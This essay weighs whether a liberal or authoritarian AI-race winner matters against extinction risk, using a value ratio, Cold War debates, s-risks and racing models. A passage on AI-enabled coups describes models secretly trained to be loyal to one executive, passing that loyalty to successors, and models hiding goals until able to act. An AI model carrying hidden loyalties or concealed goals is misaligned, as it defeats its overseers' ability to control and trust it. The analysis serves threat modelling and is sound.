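Putting a ceiling on value doesn't necessarily help. Suppose one happy star system is enough to get more than halfway to the ceiling on good things, and that bad things count separately in the same way. Then one miserable star system is enough to get more than halfway to the limit on bad things. A civilisation with 10²² stars could be wonderful around all but one of them and still achieve less than half of the possible value. That is hard to accept. A few views avoid it by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think those views have serious problems of their own.

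Someone who can't choose between the theories might average them. In one of their examples, common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on two views and 0.0001 on a third, so it is worth about 0.53 if each view gets equal weight. That is far above 0.05, and it would bring r much closer to 1 if either state would probably produce a common-sense utopia. But other ways of comparing the theories give more weight to the third view, and no method is clearly right.

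But Moorhouse stresses in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the value of the best one could contain far more joy and discovery than all of history so far.

### Whether either winner would find it

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether society would aim for a near-best future. Even if such a future is a narrow target, people sometimes hit narrow targets by aiming for them. Hardly any arrangement of metal can fly, for example, but planes are common because engineers aim for the arrangements that can.

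An authoritarian-led future might be nearly as good as a liberal-led one if most powerful people came to understand what was good and wanted to bring it about. A surprising number of people who read drafts of research on this question expected even a world dictator to do this, which would put r close to 1.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people's values will converge, whether they are voters or dictators. People now agree that health and wealth are good, but these are useful for almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, people will disagree about what to use them for. We also haven't reflected for very long, and our views may move further apart as we continue, just as two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

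Superintelligent advisers might not change this. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their goals, not whether the goals are wrong. A president or a general secretary could do the same with AI. Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which might earn them $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion.

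MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about compromise. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a small minority wanted as many happy beings as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. If even a few people found the right moral view, they could get most of what mattered by trading with people who cared about something else.

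This works only if someone with the right view has something to trade, so it matters how widely power is spread. Suppose one person in 1,000 would reach the right view after reflection. If 20 people ruled the world, there would be about a 2 percent chance that any of them would reach it, whereas if a million people shared power, about a thousand of them probably would. This seems a better reason to expect a low r than OscarD's point about where moral progress began, because it doesn't assume that Westerners are wiser than anyone else.

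But spreading power also has drawbacks. A majority might see no point in something that a minority values immensely, and ban it. Independent groups could also threaten each other. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice could threaten to torture millions of them unless Bob hands over his galaxies. A dictator with no rivals would neither make nor face such threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even a few threats carried out could destroy much of the future's value, and they aren't sure that any legal system could reliably prevent them. A liberal-led future would therefore need some central enforcement as well as variety.

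In an earlier book, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if we survive, at less than 1 percent of what it might be. Because of these arguments, he has raised that estimate to between 5 and 10 percent.

### How missing the target affects r

A narrow target can push r in either direction. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a near-best future is worth 1 and any other future in which we survive is worth 0.05. A liberal lead reaches the near-best future with 10 percent probability and an authoritarian lead with 2 percent, after allowing for the chance that neither state's power lasts. Then

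liberal-led future: 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145

authoritarian-led future: 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069

and r is 0.069 / 0.145, or about 0.48. In the running example of racing and restraint, the break-even extinction risk would be 22 percent. Other assumptions give very different results.

| Liberal lead reaches a near-best future | Authoritarian lead does | Value of any other future | r | Break-even risk |
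|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.05 | 0.48 | 22% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.93 | 7% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.5 | 0.93 | 7% |
| 10% | 2% | 0 | 0.20 | 32% |

The liberal state is five times as likely to reach the target in every row. In the second row, both states almost always miss, so that advantage hardly matters. In the third, ordinary futures are good enough that missing the target loses less value. In the last, only a near-best future has any value, so r is 2 divided by 10.

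Someone who thinks great futures are extremely hard to reach therefore has to say how hard they are for each winner. If even liberal democracies would almost certainly fail, that is a reason to put survival first, provided that ordinary futures are worth something, whereas if only an open society has a real chance, that is a reason to care who leads. The 10 and 2 percent are guesses, and OscarD's evidence isn't strong enough to rule out a ratio of two to one. If the authoritarian state's chance were 5 percent, r would be 0.67.

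### Who wins when a democracy leads

The formula treats the liberal state as the winner if its companies or government build decisive AI first, but particular people will control that AI. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, wrote that people assume an American victory would put "democracy" in charge, rather than whoever held power at that moment.

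Dictators have to worry that their soldiers will change sides, as Romania's did in 1989. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check in democracies too, because a leader could use obedient machines to replace people who might refuse orders.

In one scenario, a military hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which comes first if the two conflict. When the head of state orders the robots to surround the legislature, they might obey.

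The coup could also come from an AI company. Its chief executive might order the company's AI to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would build the same loyalty into their successors, until some of them controlled weapons. Researchers have shown that a model can hide a goal until it gets a chance to act on it. A few officials might instead keep the best AI for themselves and have millions of copies plan their takeover while everyone else used older models. They might not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for some past coups.

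Suppose there is a 35 percent chance of such a seizure after a liberal lead, and that the usurpers would be no better than the authoritarian rival. The liberal-led future is then worth

0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × r

instead of 1, so the gap between the two futures shrinks from 1 − r to 0.65 × (1 − r). The seizure risk removes exactly 35 percent of it. If r was 0.48, the liberal-led future falls to 0.82, the new ratio is 0.48 / 0.82 = 0.58, and the break-even risk drops from 22 to 18 percent.

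That is a smaller change than we might have expected, because the liberal state still keeps its freedom almost two times out of three. The effect is much larger if racing makes a seizure of power more likely, for instance because the government puts all AI development into one secret project. Suppose the chance of a seizure is 10 percent under restraint and 35 percent under racing. Then the break-even risk is only about 10 percent, compared with the 5 percent that restraint already carries. A government that races to protect democracy should therefore take into account how much racing endangers it at home.

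People who seize power in a liberal state might be worse rulers than its authoritarian rival. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson points out that people who seize power for themselves are more likely than average to be callous, manipulative or sadistic. An established ruling party has many members with some interest in restraining one another. But some people behave badly because it helps them get ahead, and a ruler with complete security and endless wealth would have less reason to. Davidson still leans toward thinking a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover.

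Suppose a usurper's future would be worth only 0.2, while the future of an authoritarian state that avoided a coup would be worth 0.48. If only the liberal state faces the 35 percent risk of a coup, r rises to 0.66. But a coup could also happen in Beijing, and if both states face the same risk, r is 0.53, close to its starting value.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* expects usurpers to make it easy for misaligned AI to take over, since they would have to trust their AI systems and could hardly use people to check them. A coup that failed this way would count toward the risk of extinction rather than r.

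Citizens could also lose power without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that voting and consumer choice could lose their influence as AI replaces human work and thought. People could keep voting while officials who no longer needed their labour had less and less reason to listen to them.

Solving alignment would leave the danger that someone uses AI to seize power, and could make that danger last longer. An AI that always does what its operator wants helps a bad operator as much as a good one. Bostrom distinguishes "transition risks", which come from going through a change, from "state risks", which last as long as the new situation does. Misaligned AI is mainly a transition risk, because most of the danger would pass once we knew how to build AI that does what we intend. Perfectly obedient AI creates a state risk. If its controllers had a 1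 percent chance each year of misusing it to seize power, the total chance would reach 35 percent after 43 years and 63 percent after a century.

One response is to build AI that refuses to serve any individual in this way. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by instructing its Claude models, in a constitution quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic itself asks. This protects us only if training makes the model follow the rule and nobody powerful can order a version without it. The trade-off is that an AI that can refuse a tyrant's orders can also refuse a legitimate government's orders.

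Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend outside audits for secret loyalties, several independent suppliers of military AI, and a rule against any one person commanding enough machines to stage a coup. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but think the protections could still greatly lower the risk of someone seizing power. Any reduction in that risk makes a liberal lead more valuable. Cutting it from 35 to 5 percent, for example, would restore 30 percent of the original gap between the two futures. The protections need not slow AI down very much.

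### Mistakes that a liberal winner could make permanent

A liberal state might stay free and still get something important wrong. By 2025, people were slaughtering over 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year. Many of those farms are in free countries, where most voters have not treated this as a moral catastrophe, though it may be one.

Liberal societies have corrected terrible wrongs before, such as slavery and denying women the vote. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the victims could protest, strike and persuade. Chickens can't, so past progress is weak evidence that we will ever treat them well. We might also design digital minds to enjoy their servitude and never complain. Keeping them as servants could still be wrong, even though nobody would be asking for change.

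Every choice about how to treat digital minds may be risky. If the law treats them as ordinary software, their owners could copy, alter and delete trillions of beings whose lives matter. If they get full voting rights, they could soon outnumber humans and control everything, which would be a disaster if they turned out to have no feelings or if human values mattered in some special way.

The effect of such mistakes on r depends on how likely each state is to make them. Suppose a mistake about digital minds would destroy 80 percent of the future's value. If both states were certain to make it, each future would be worth a fifth as much and r would stay at 0.48. If the authoritarian state were certain to make it and the liberal state had only a 50 percent chance, r would fall to 0.16. If those chances were reversed, r would be about 1.4 and we should prefer the authoritarian state to win.

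There is some reason to expect the liberal state to do better. OscarD thinks Western countries are more likely to extend moral concern to animals, though American factory farms are awful too. But liberal principles could also protect cruelty. If a rich person wanted to run a private world full of suffering digital minds, a government committed to property rights and privacy might not intervene. An authoritarian government could ban such worlds everywhere if it cared about digital minds, or make them compulsory if it didn't.

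Mistakes that both states would make don't affect r, but preventing them could do more good than winning. If the two states have even chances and r is 0.48, guaranteeing a liberal lead would make the expected future about 36 percent better. Preventing a mistake that would halve the future's value under either state would make it 100 percent better. Someone in Shanghai who persuaded Chinese AI developers to take digital minds seriously might therefore do a lot of good even if China won the race.

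A liberal winner could also avoid deciding too much too soon. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* explains that MacAskill wants us to aim for "viatopia", a temporary state of society from which it can guide itself toward a near-best future, instead of committing now to one narrow idea of the best future. For example, the winner might delay claims on other star systems because those claims could be permanent.

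Leaving everything open to revision would be dangerous too, since a later majority could vote to abolish elections. A constitution might make elections and free speech permanent but let each generation revise the law on digital minds. Its drafters would still have to decide whether digital minds could vote on that law.

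## Whether survival under permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction

During the Cold War, many people asked whether human extinction would be better than life under Communism. "Better dead than Red" caught on among American anti-communists in the 1950s, and supporters of nuclear disarmament answered with "better Red than dead". In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that the "better dead" attitude could return in an AI race. They want to prevent this, but they also think AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and fear of such a regime could make it seem reasonable to gamble with everyone's lives.

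The slogan likens extinction to one brave person's decision to die, a comparison the British philosopher Bertrand Russell objected to. In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) approves of the American revolutionary Patrick Henry's demand for liberty or death because Henry's death might have helped to free other Americans. But a nuclear war might leave nobody to free. The best outcome Russell could imagine from such a war was a harsh government that rationed every necessity, so the war could not produce the liberty it was supposed to defend.

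### Whether tyranny can be outlived

In 1958 Bertrand Russell wrote that if Communist domination and human extinction were the only alternatives left, domination would be the lesser evil. The American philosopher Sidney Hook disagreed, and they debated the question in the magazine *The New Leader*. According to Russell's *Autobiography*, Hook thought Russian rule over the world would be so dreadful that human extinction would be better.

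Neither man recommended his side of this choice as a policy. The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter* points out that Russell's book on nuclear war never advocates surrender. Hook (1962) called it "patently absurd" to think the West had to choose between war and surrender, since deterrence was already preventing both. Another contributor to the same symposium, *The Cold War and the West* (1962), dismissed both slogans and thought it pointless to choose in advance while other options remained. But governments were already taking risks with nuclear weapons, and how much risk they should have taken depended partly on how bad losing would be.

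Russell argued mainly that tyrannies end. Many dreadful ones had been "reformed or swept away", and things could improve as long as people existed. His example was the Mongol Empire, where only a generation separated the horrible Genghis Khan from the admirable Kublai Khan. Russell conceded that Hook could have found plenty of counterexamples, and that his own case was an appeal to hope and "not a logical argument".

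Russell gave up too much there, because he didn't need to show that recovery was likely. Suppose extinction is worth 0, permanent tyranny −0.1, and a free future 1, even if it follows a period of tyranny. Survival under tyranny is then better than extinction if the chance of recovery is above about 9 percent. Later events also supported his case. In 1961 he wrote that Franco's Spain had almost as little liberty as Khrushchev's Russia. Franco's dictatorship was gone within 20 years, and the Soviet Union within 31.

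One of Hook's replies was that surrender might not even save us. Once China had nuclear weapons, it might fight the Soviet Union, and the West could end up "both Red and Dead". The fear was reasonable, since Soviet and Chinese troops did fight on their border in 1969.

Hook also doubted that people could free themselves. He noted that resistance to Hitler had depended on countries that were still free or at least hostile to him. A Communist government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any town that didn't hand over its resistance fighters. In 1937 the French pacifist Jean Giono said he would rather be a living German than a dead Frenchman. Most French people outlived the German occupation, but only because millions of people elsewhere had rejected Giono's view.

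Finally, Hook asked what we could say to those who died fighting Hitler if we accepted a similar tyranny in order to survive. The question is moving, but it's a weak reason to prefer extinction. Most of them fought so that other people could live in freedom, and extinction would defeat that aim completely.

### Whether life without freedom is worth preserving

In his 1958 book on the atom bomb, published in English as *The Future of Mankind*, the German philosopher Karl Jaspers argued that totalitarian rule threatened any life worth living, just as the bomb threatened life itself. He held that people could be justified in risking everything, including humanity's survival, to preserve a free life, because such a life was more than mere existence.

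The Nazis forced Jaspers out of his university post because his wife was Jewish, and the couple were facing deportation when American troops reached Heidelberg in 1945. He hoped humanity could avoid both totalitarian rule and extinction. Andren explains that Jaspers thought humanity would most likely destroy itself, but could be saved by states accepting treaties and shared institutions that limited their sovereignty.

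We can respect someone who would rather die than live without freedom, but it is much harder to justify making that choice for eight billion other people and everyone who might come after them, many of whom would choose to live. Jaspers's own life is a reason to doubt that death is better than life under tyranny, since he lived under the Nazis for twelve years and wrote some of his best-known books afterwards.

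In 1958, the writer Irving Kristol asked whether having no world at all could ever be better than having certain kinds of world. Wrigley (1958) replied in a letter to *The Spectator* that it could not, because liberty, prosperity and all other values depend on people existing. This argument shows that extinction would contain nothing good, but not that every alternative would be better, because suffering also depends on someone existing.

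### Early attempts at a calculation

In the early 1980s, philosophers tried to compare the risks more exactly. Douglas Lackey's *Missiles and Morals* (1982) made a utilitarian case for the United States to give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own. Lackey later restated the argument's condition in *Immoral Risks*. Utilitarians could support deterrence only if a one-sided attack on a disarmed America was more than fifteen times as likely as a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence.

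The factor of fifteen implies that a two-sided war would be about fifteen times as bad as an attack on a disarmed America. If a disarmed America had a 15 percent chance of being attacked, deterrence would have to keep the chance of a two-sided war below 1 percent to be the better policy. Lackey didn't believe that deterrence was that much safer, and concluded that America should disarm.

This condition compares one kind of nuclear attack with another. It leaves out Hook's greatest fear, that the Soviet Union might get its way by threats and then rule indefinitely without firing a missile.

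Gregory Kavka took that danger more seriously. His reply, *Doubts About Unilateral Disarmament* (1983), questioned whether disarmament would be as safe as Lackey thought. In earlier work on deterrence, Kavka had assumed that we could tell which disaster was more likely but couldn't measure the probabilities. He argued that if two disasters are of roughly the same order of magnitude, it is rational to choose the policy less likely to end in disaster. He thought Soviet domination of a disarmed America was more likely than nuclear war under deterrence, so he favoured deterrence.

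McMahan (1986) reached the opposite conclusion by treating the disasters as unequal. His principle was that making a bad outcome more likely is worthwhile if it makes a much worse one less likely, provided the increase in probability isn't much larger than the decrease and there are no other serious drawbacks. He favoured giving up nuclear weapons and defending the country without them.

The value ratio, r, shows what separates these two rules. To simplify, suppose nuclear war means extinction, deterrence prevents Soviet domination, and disarmament prevents nuclear war. Let x be the chance of war under deterrence, y the chance of domination after disarmament, and r the value of a Soviet-dominated future compared with a free one. Deterrence has the higher expected value when

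x < y × (1 − r)

If y is 50 percent and r is 0.9, deterrence is better only if the chance of war is below 5 percent. If r is 0, it is better whenever the chance of war is below 50 percent. Kavka's rule is reasonable when r is close to 0, because the two disasters are then about equally bad, and McMahan's is better when r is close to 1. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about disarmament, because only one of them thinks Soviet rule would be almost as bad as extinction.

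### What AI changes

Russell's hope depended on tyrants dying, changing their minds or losing power. AI could prevent all three, as explained in the discussion of lock-in, so a ruler like Genghis Khan might never be succeeded by a milder one like Kublai. A regime that ruled the whole world would also leave no free country that could help its subjects.

Hook's argument was also weaker in his time than it would be now. A Soviet government that ruled the world with nuclear weapons would still have needed millions of people to guard its camps and hunt for rebels, and Hook wrote that the Kremlin was unsure of its people's loyalty. A government with perfectly obedient machines would not need to rely on those people.

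Even so, permanence makes tyranny worse than extinction only if life under it would be bad enough. In the example where permanent tyranny was worth −0.1, survival was better whenever the chance of recovery exceeded 9 percent. The chance of recovery would have to exceed 50 percent if permanent tyranny were worth −1, and about 91 percent if it were worth −10.

Toby Ord counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord distinguishes three types according to who wants them.

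- In an undesired dystopia, hardly anyone wants the world they live in, but no one can change it alone. Competing states might have to spend everything on weapons because any state that stopped would lose.
- In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes its wishes on everyone else, like the rulers in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
- In a desired dystopia, people want the world they have because they are mistaken about what matters. They might all be content while their economy runs on minds that suffer.

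The most obvious danger of an authoritarian victory is an enforced dystopia, which could become a desired one after a few generations of propaganda. But dystopia could also arise without an authoritarian victory. An undesired dystopia could develop if nobody won the AI race and every state had to keep arming, and voters in a free country could choose a desired one. Rendall and colleagues think it is reasonable to fear enduring totalitarian rule, but warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also give power to dictators in the United States.

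### Less value, almost none, or less than none

The dystopias Ord describes are catastrophes because humanity would lose nearly everything it could have achieved, but that loss doesn't make them worse than extinction. People who say that permanent tyranny would be "as bad as death" could mean any of three things, with very different implications.

| Claim about permanent tyranny | Example value (free future = 1, extinction = 0) | Better outcome |
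|---|---|---|
| It has less value than a free future | 0.6 | Survival |
| It has almost no value | 0.01 | Survival, barely |
| It has negative value | −0.5 | Extinction |

Most complaints about dictatorship support only the first claim. Censorship slows science and makes novels duller, and many people never get to live as they want, but their lives may still be good. The argument that only a narrow range of futures would be great could support the second claim, even for a tyranny with a hundred billion contented subjects, but killing those subjects would not benefit them.

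Extinction could be preferable only if the third claim is true. For that, the bad in such a future must outweigh all the good, including friendships and happy childhoods.

Whether r is slightly above or slightly below zero hardly matters for a decision about racing, though, because the break-even risk is almost the same either way. Even if r is negative, survival is still worth having now when tyranny is as likely as not, as long as r is above −1.

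### How a future could be worse than nothing

The argument that survival could be worse than extinction comes mainly from people who study "s-risks", or risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Tobias Baumann, an s-risk researcher, distinguishes suffering that arises as a side effect from suffering that someone wants to cause. Factory farming is an example of the first kind, because farmers don't want hens to suffer but use cages because they are cheap. Digital workers might suffer in the same way in an AI economy, and a dictator could stop anyone from objecting.

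Deliberate cruelty could be much worse per victim than indifference. A farmer who is indifferent to pain will sometimes avoid hurting an animal because an injury would cost money, while someone who wants the animal to suffer will look for ways to increase its pain.

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Baumann worry about leaders who are narcissistic, manipulative, callous and sadistic. They think Hitler, Stalin and Mao had many of these traits, and that advanced technology could give such a person far more lasting power. Sadism matters especially here because a sadist would still have a motive for cruelty after gaining complete security and wealth. As the discussion of coups noted, such a ruler would no longer need to frighten rivals with terror or obtain forced labour from camps, the way Stalin did.

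Rulers might also torture people because they thought it was just. In a cross-cultural survey, researchers asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it". Roughly 16 to 19 percent of respondents in China consistently endorsed eternal extreme punishment, compared with 10 to 14 percent in the United States. These figures exclude careless or inconsistent respondents, which left about 1,084 people across several countries.

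Respondents counted under the main measure only if they agreed with creating hell, chose "Forever" from eleven possible lengths of punishment, and said that at least 1 percent of people deserved it. Agreement with individual statements was usually much higher.

Readers have good reason to be careful with these results. The researchers removed nearly two thirds of the full sample of 2,980 people. Before this filtering, a quarter of the Chinese respondents appeared to think that at least 58 percent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. After it, the 58 percent figure fell to 10 percent. A critic inferred that Chinese respondents had answered less carefully on average, and that even the filtered Chinese data might be less reliable.

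Clare Harris, who analysed the survey, replied that the main result barely changed when the attention checks were dropped, and that random answers would rarely meet the definition. Someone who picked durations at random would choose "Forever" only one time in eleven. With an even chance of also agreeing about hell, they would qualify less than 5 percent of the time, so random answers should have lowered the totals. But people who agree with whatever they read, or always pick the last option, would raise them. The survey is decent evidence that a substantial minority in both countries likes the idea of hell, but weak evidence that the idea is more popular in China.

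How the two states distribute power matters more to the comparison than the difference between 17 and 12 percent. If one randomly chosen person ruled the world, the chance that they had endorsed eternal torture in a survey would be roughly one in six or one in eight. In a democracy, the other 88 percent could vote against it. But dictators aren't chosen at random, and agreeing with a sentence online is much easier than carrying out torture. Property rights in a free society could also protect people who endorse such torture, as noted earlier.

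### Ordinary lives under dictators

The main reason to doubt that authoritarian futures would be worse than extinction is that many people have lived under dictators and wanted to go on living. More than a billion people live under the Chinese Communist Party today. They fall in love, argue with their parents and go on holiday, and few would say it would have been better if nobody in China had ever been born.

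Even under much crueller regimes, most people escaped the worst treatment. In the early 1950s, Soviet camps and labour colonies held about 2.5 million people out of a population of around 180 million, or 1.4 percent. If everyone else's life was mildly good, the total would be negative only if prisoners' lives were, on average, more than about 70 times as bad as the others' were good. This calculation understates the suffering under Stalin, because many people outside the camps were hungry, bereaved or terrified. But under his successors the camps shrank and most people's lives improved.

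People may cling to life even when it contains more bad than good, since evolution has given us a strong fear of death. But it would be strange to dismiss what nearly everyone says about their own life because we disapprove of their government.

Past dictatorships are an imperfect guide to permanent ones. Dictators have needed healthy workers and soldiers, which gave them some reason to keep most of their subjects alive and fed. A ruler whose AI could do that work would lose this reason, but would also lose the main reason to enslave people. Most minds in the far future might be nonhuman and not free to object to their treatment, so we could infer little about total welfare from whether humans live well.

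### How bad the worst cases would have to be

If ordinary life under a dictator is usually worth living, the case for negative value depends on rare but terrible outcomes. Suppose 95 percent of permanent tyrannies would be worth 0.1, and the other 5 percent would be deliberately cruel and worth −w. Their average value is

0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × w

which is negative if w is more than 1.9. The cruel future would have to be about twice as bad as the liberal-led future is good.

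A cruel tyranny could be many times as bad as the liberal-led future is good, because the liberal-led future might achieve only a tenth of what is possible. Call this ratio w, and set the value of extinction at 0 and of the liberal-led future at 1. If the worst possible future is as bad as the best is good, a ruler who devoted everything to causing suffering would make w equal to 10, and permanent tyranny would be worth about −0.4 on average. If the ruler spent only a hundredth of all resources on cruelty, w would be at most 0.1 and the average would be about 0.09. Whether permanent tyranny is worse than extinction in expectation could therefore depend on how much a few sadists or fanatics would spend on cruelty, which we have almost no way of estimating.

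The authoritarian-led future as a whole would still have positive value unless permanent tyranny was likely. If permanent tyranny has a value of −0.4 and a 20 percent chance of happening, and all other futures are as good as the liberal-led one, then r = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = 0.72. With the same values, r would be negative only if the chance of permanent tyranny exceeded about 71 percent.

Someone who gives suffering ten times as much weight, setting w at 100, would get a different answer. Permanent tyranny would then be worth about −4.9, and a 20 percent chance of it would bring r down to −0.18. But they would also have to apply that weight to any suffering in the liberal-led future, which might then be worth much less than they had assumed.

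## Whether racing raises the risk of extinction

The value ratio, r, determines how much extra extinction risk a better winner could justify, but nobody has measured how much risk racing would add. No one has built a superintelligence yet, so the evidence consists of models, arguments about what happens when developers hurry, and the record of companies and governments so far.

### How fear of a rival makes both sides less careful

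*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that a team can win through skill or recklessness. Each team has a skill level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds advanced AI first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For example, a team with skill 0.7 and safety 0.5 would beat a team with skill 0.9 and safety 0.8. The risk of disaster would then be 50 percent, compared with 20 percent if the more skilful team had won.

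In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the team's "enmity" toward its rivals. On this scale, r is the value of a rival's success, so e equals 1 − r. Someone who puts r at 0.1 has an enmity of 0.9, even if they don't hate anyone. The model leaves out enmities above 1, which would mean a negative r.

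Both sides have the same enmity in this model, so it describes two governments that each think the other's victory would be bad. If both were impartial and agreed that a liberal-led future would be better, the authoritarian government would have no reason to race.

Suppose there are n teams, their skill can fall anywhere between 0 and µ with equal probability, and nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth s × e, because the alternative is a win by an equally careful rival. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens when

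s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, they take every precaution.

With two teams and µ = 1, neither team cuts safety as long as each thinks the other's victory would be at least half as good as its own. If each puts r at 0.1, safety falls to 1 / (0.9 × 2) = 0.56, and the chance of disaster is 44 percent. In the running example, someone with r at 0.1 could justify a 36 percent extinction risk in return for a chance of winning 30 percentage points higher. Here the risk is larger, and neither team is more likely to win, because both cut safety by the same amount.

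With five teams, the 44 percent rises to 78 percent. If skill mattered twice as much (µ = 2), two teams with the same enmity would take every precaution, because they would gain too little by being reckless.

Knowing more about the competition usually makes things worse. For two teams and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| r, as each team sees its rival | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
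|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |

When teams know only their own skill, the weaker ones take the most risk. When they know everyone's, the risk depends mainly on the gap in skill between the top two. To overtake the leader, the second team has to be less safe than the leader by the size of that gap. If r is 0.1 and the gap is 0.2, overtaking is worthwhile until the leader's safety falls to 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22. If r is 0.8, the leader can take every precaution with the same gap.

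The percentages mean little, since nobody knows µ and the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. The effect of enmity is more believable. If some people persuade Americans that a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as extinction, and others persuade the Chinese that an American victory would be, together they may make extinction more likely, even if they are all sincere.

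### Why haste could make AI harder to control

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin by listing five things that could go wrong: takeover by misaligned AI, preventive war, misuse, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users want. If each had an independent 3 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 14 percent. Solving the alignment problem would directly remove only the takeover risk, and that risk might return, since a later, more powerful system could be misaligned even if the first AGI was safe.

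Several of these dangers need political solutions. Governments would have to keep AGI away from terrorists, and the United States and China would have to settle what happens to whichever of them loses the race, so that it doesn't start a war. Better AI might help, since language models have already helped people with different political views find common ground. But a legislature needs time to debate a law, and voters need time to understand it. A race leaves less time for both, and the secrecy that protects a lead keeps the public from knowing what to debate.

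Safety research also depends on developers being able to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares the most capable AI a developer can handle safely with the most capable AI it has built. Much safety research consists of tests that warn when a developer is about to build AI more capable than it can handle safely. Such a warning is of little use to a company under too much competitive pressure to stop.

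Speed also reduces the amount of safety research. Suppose each generation of AI would normally be the best available for twelve months and spend 20 percent of its working time on safety. If a race halves both figures, each generation does a quarter as much safety work before a more dangerous one replaces it.

Advocates of racing can reply that safety researchers need powerful systems to study, and that AI may soon do most of the safety research. Slowing AI down would then slow that research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this reduces the benefit of going slowly. But this argument mainly supports reaching a useful level of capability and staying there for a while, which is hard with a rival close behind.

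Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that people who think the stakes of winning are highest should also expect racing to be most dangerous. These people expect superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. To do so, a superintelligence would have to outclass every other country's AI as well as its armed forces, so it would probably have to improve extremely fast. That would leave the least time to check that methods of control still work. In the formula, the reasons for lowering r are often reasons for lowering S too.

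A race may also bring in developers who are overconfident about safety. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If ten developers each had a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system was safe to launch, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one of them would launch it.

### Paths to war

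Nuclear war has to be counted differently from AI takeover, because it could kill billions of people and still leave survivors to rebuild, as in Parfit's 99 percent war. Suppose racing adds five percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war, and one such war in fifty would lead to extinction. Extinction risk would then rise by only a tenth of a point, whereas an extra five-point chance of AI takeover would count in full. The added risk of war would still give anyone who cares about people alive today a very strong reason not to race.

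Some of the other dangers don't belong in S either. Misuse by the winner mostly makes winning less valuable. Collapse or a gradual loss of power counts as extinction here only if the future it leaves has almost no value.

A race could lead to war in several ways, including the attacks on data centres discussed earlier. Katzke and Futerman mention a war game about such a race in which lagging countries regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

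AI weaker than superintelligence could be dangerous too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that it might find submarines that are now safely hidden, disable command systems with swarms of drones, or leave leaders only minutes to decide what to do. A government that expected to lose its missiles would be tempted to launch them first. The government might also let machines decide whether to launch, which has a precedent in the Soviet "dead hand" system. Rendall and colleagues add that a secret cyberattack could leave both sides confident of winning, because the victim wouldn't know that its weapons had stopped working.

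But Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that a government would start a preventive war. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing a nuclear power to stop what looks like harmless research would be hard to justify. The first reason is only partly reassuring, because leaders who don't believe in superintelligence are also less likely to notice that they are losing control of it.

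### Whether two sensible governments would race

Because of these risks, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state does best by copying its rival, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their final table, each state gets 5 if both hold back, because cooperation reduces the risks and has benefits of its own. Each gets 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Katzke and Futerman describe the same situation with payoffs of 10, 1, 2 and 0 in place of 5, 1, 3 and 0.

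The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much trust such an argument requires. In their table, holding back has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival will race is below 67 percent. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the threshold is 89 percent.

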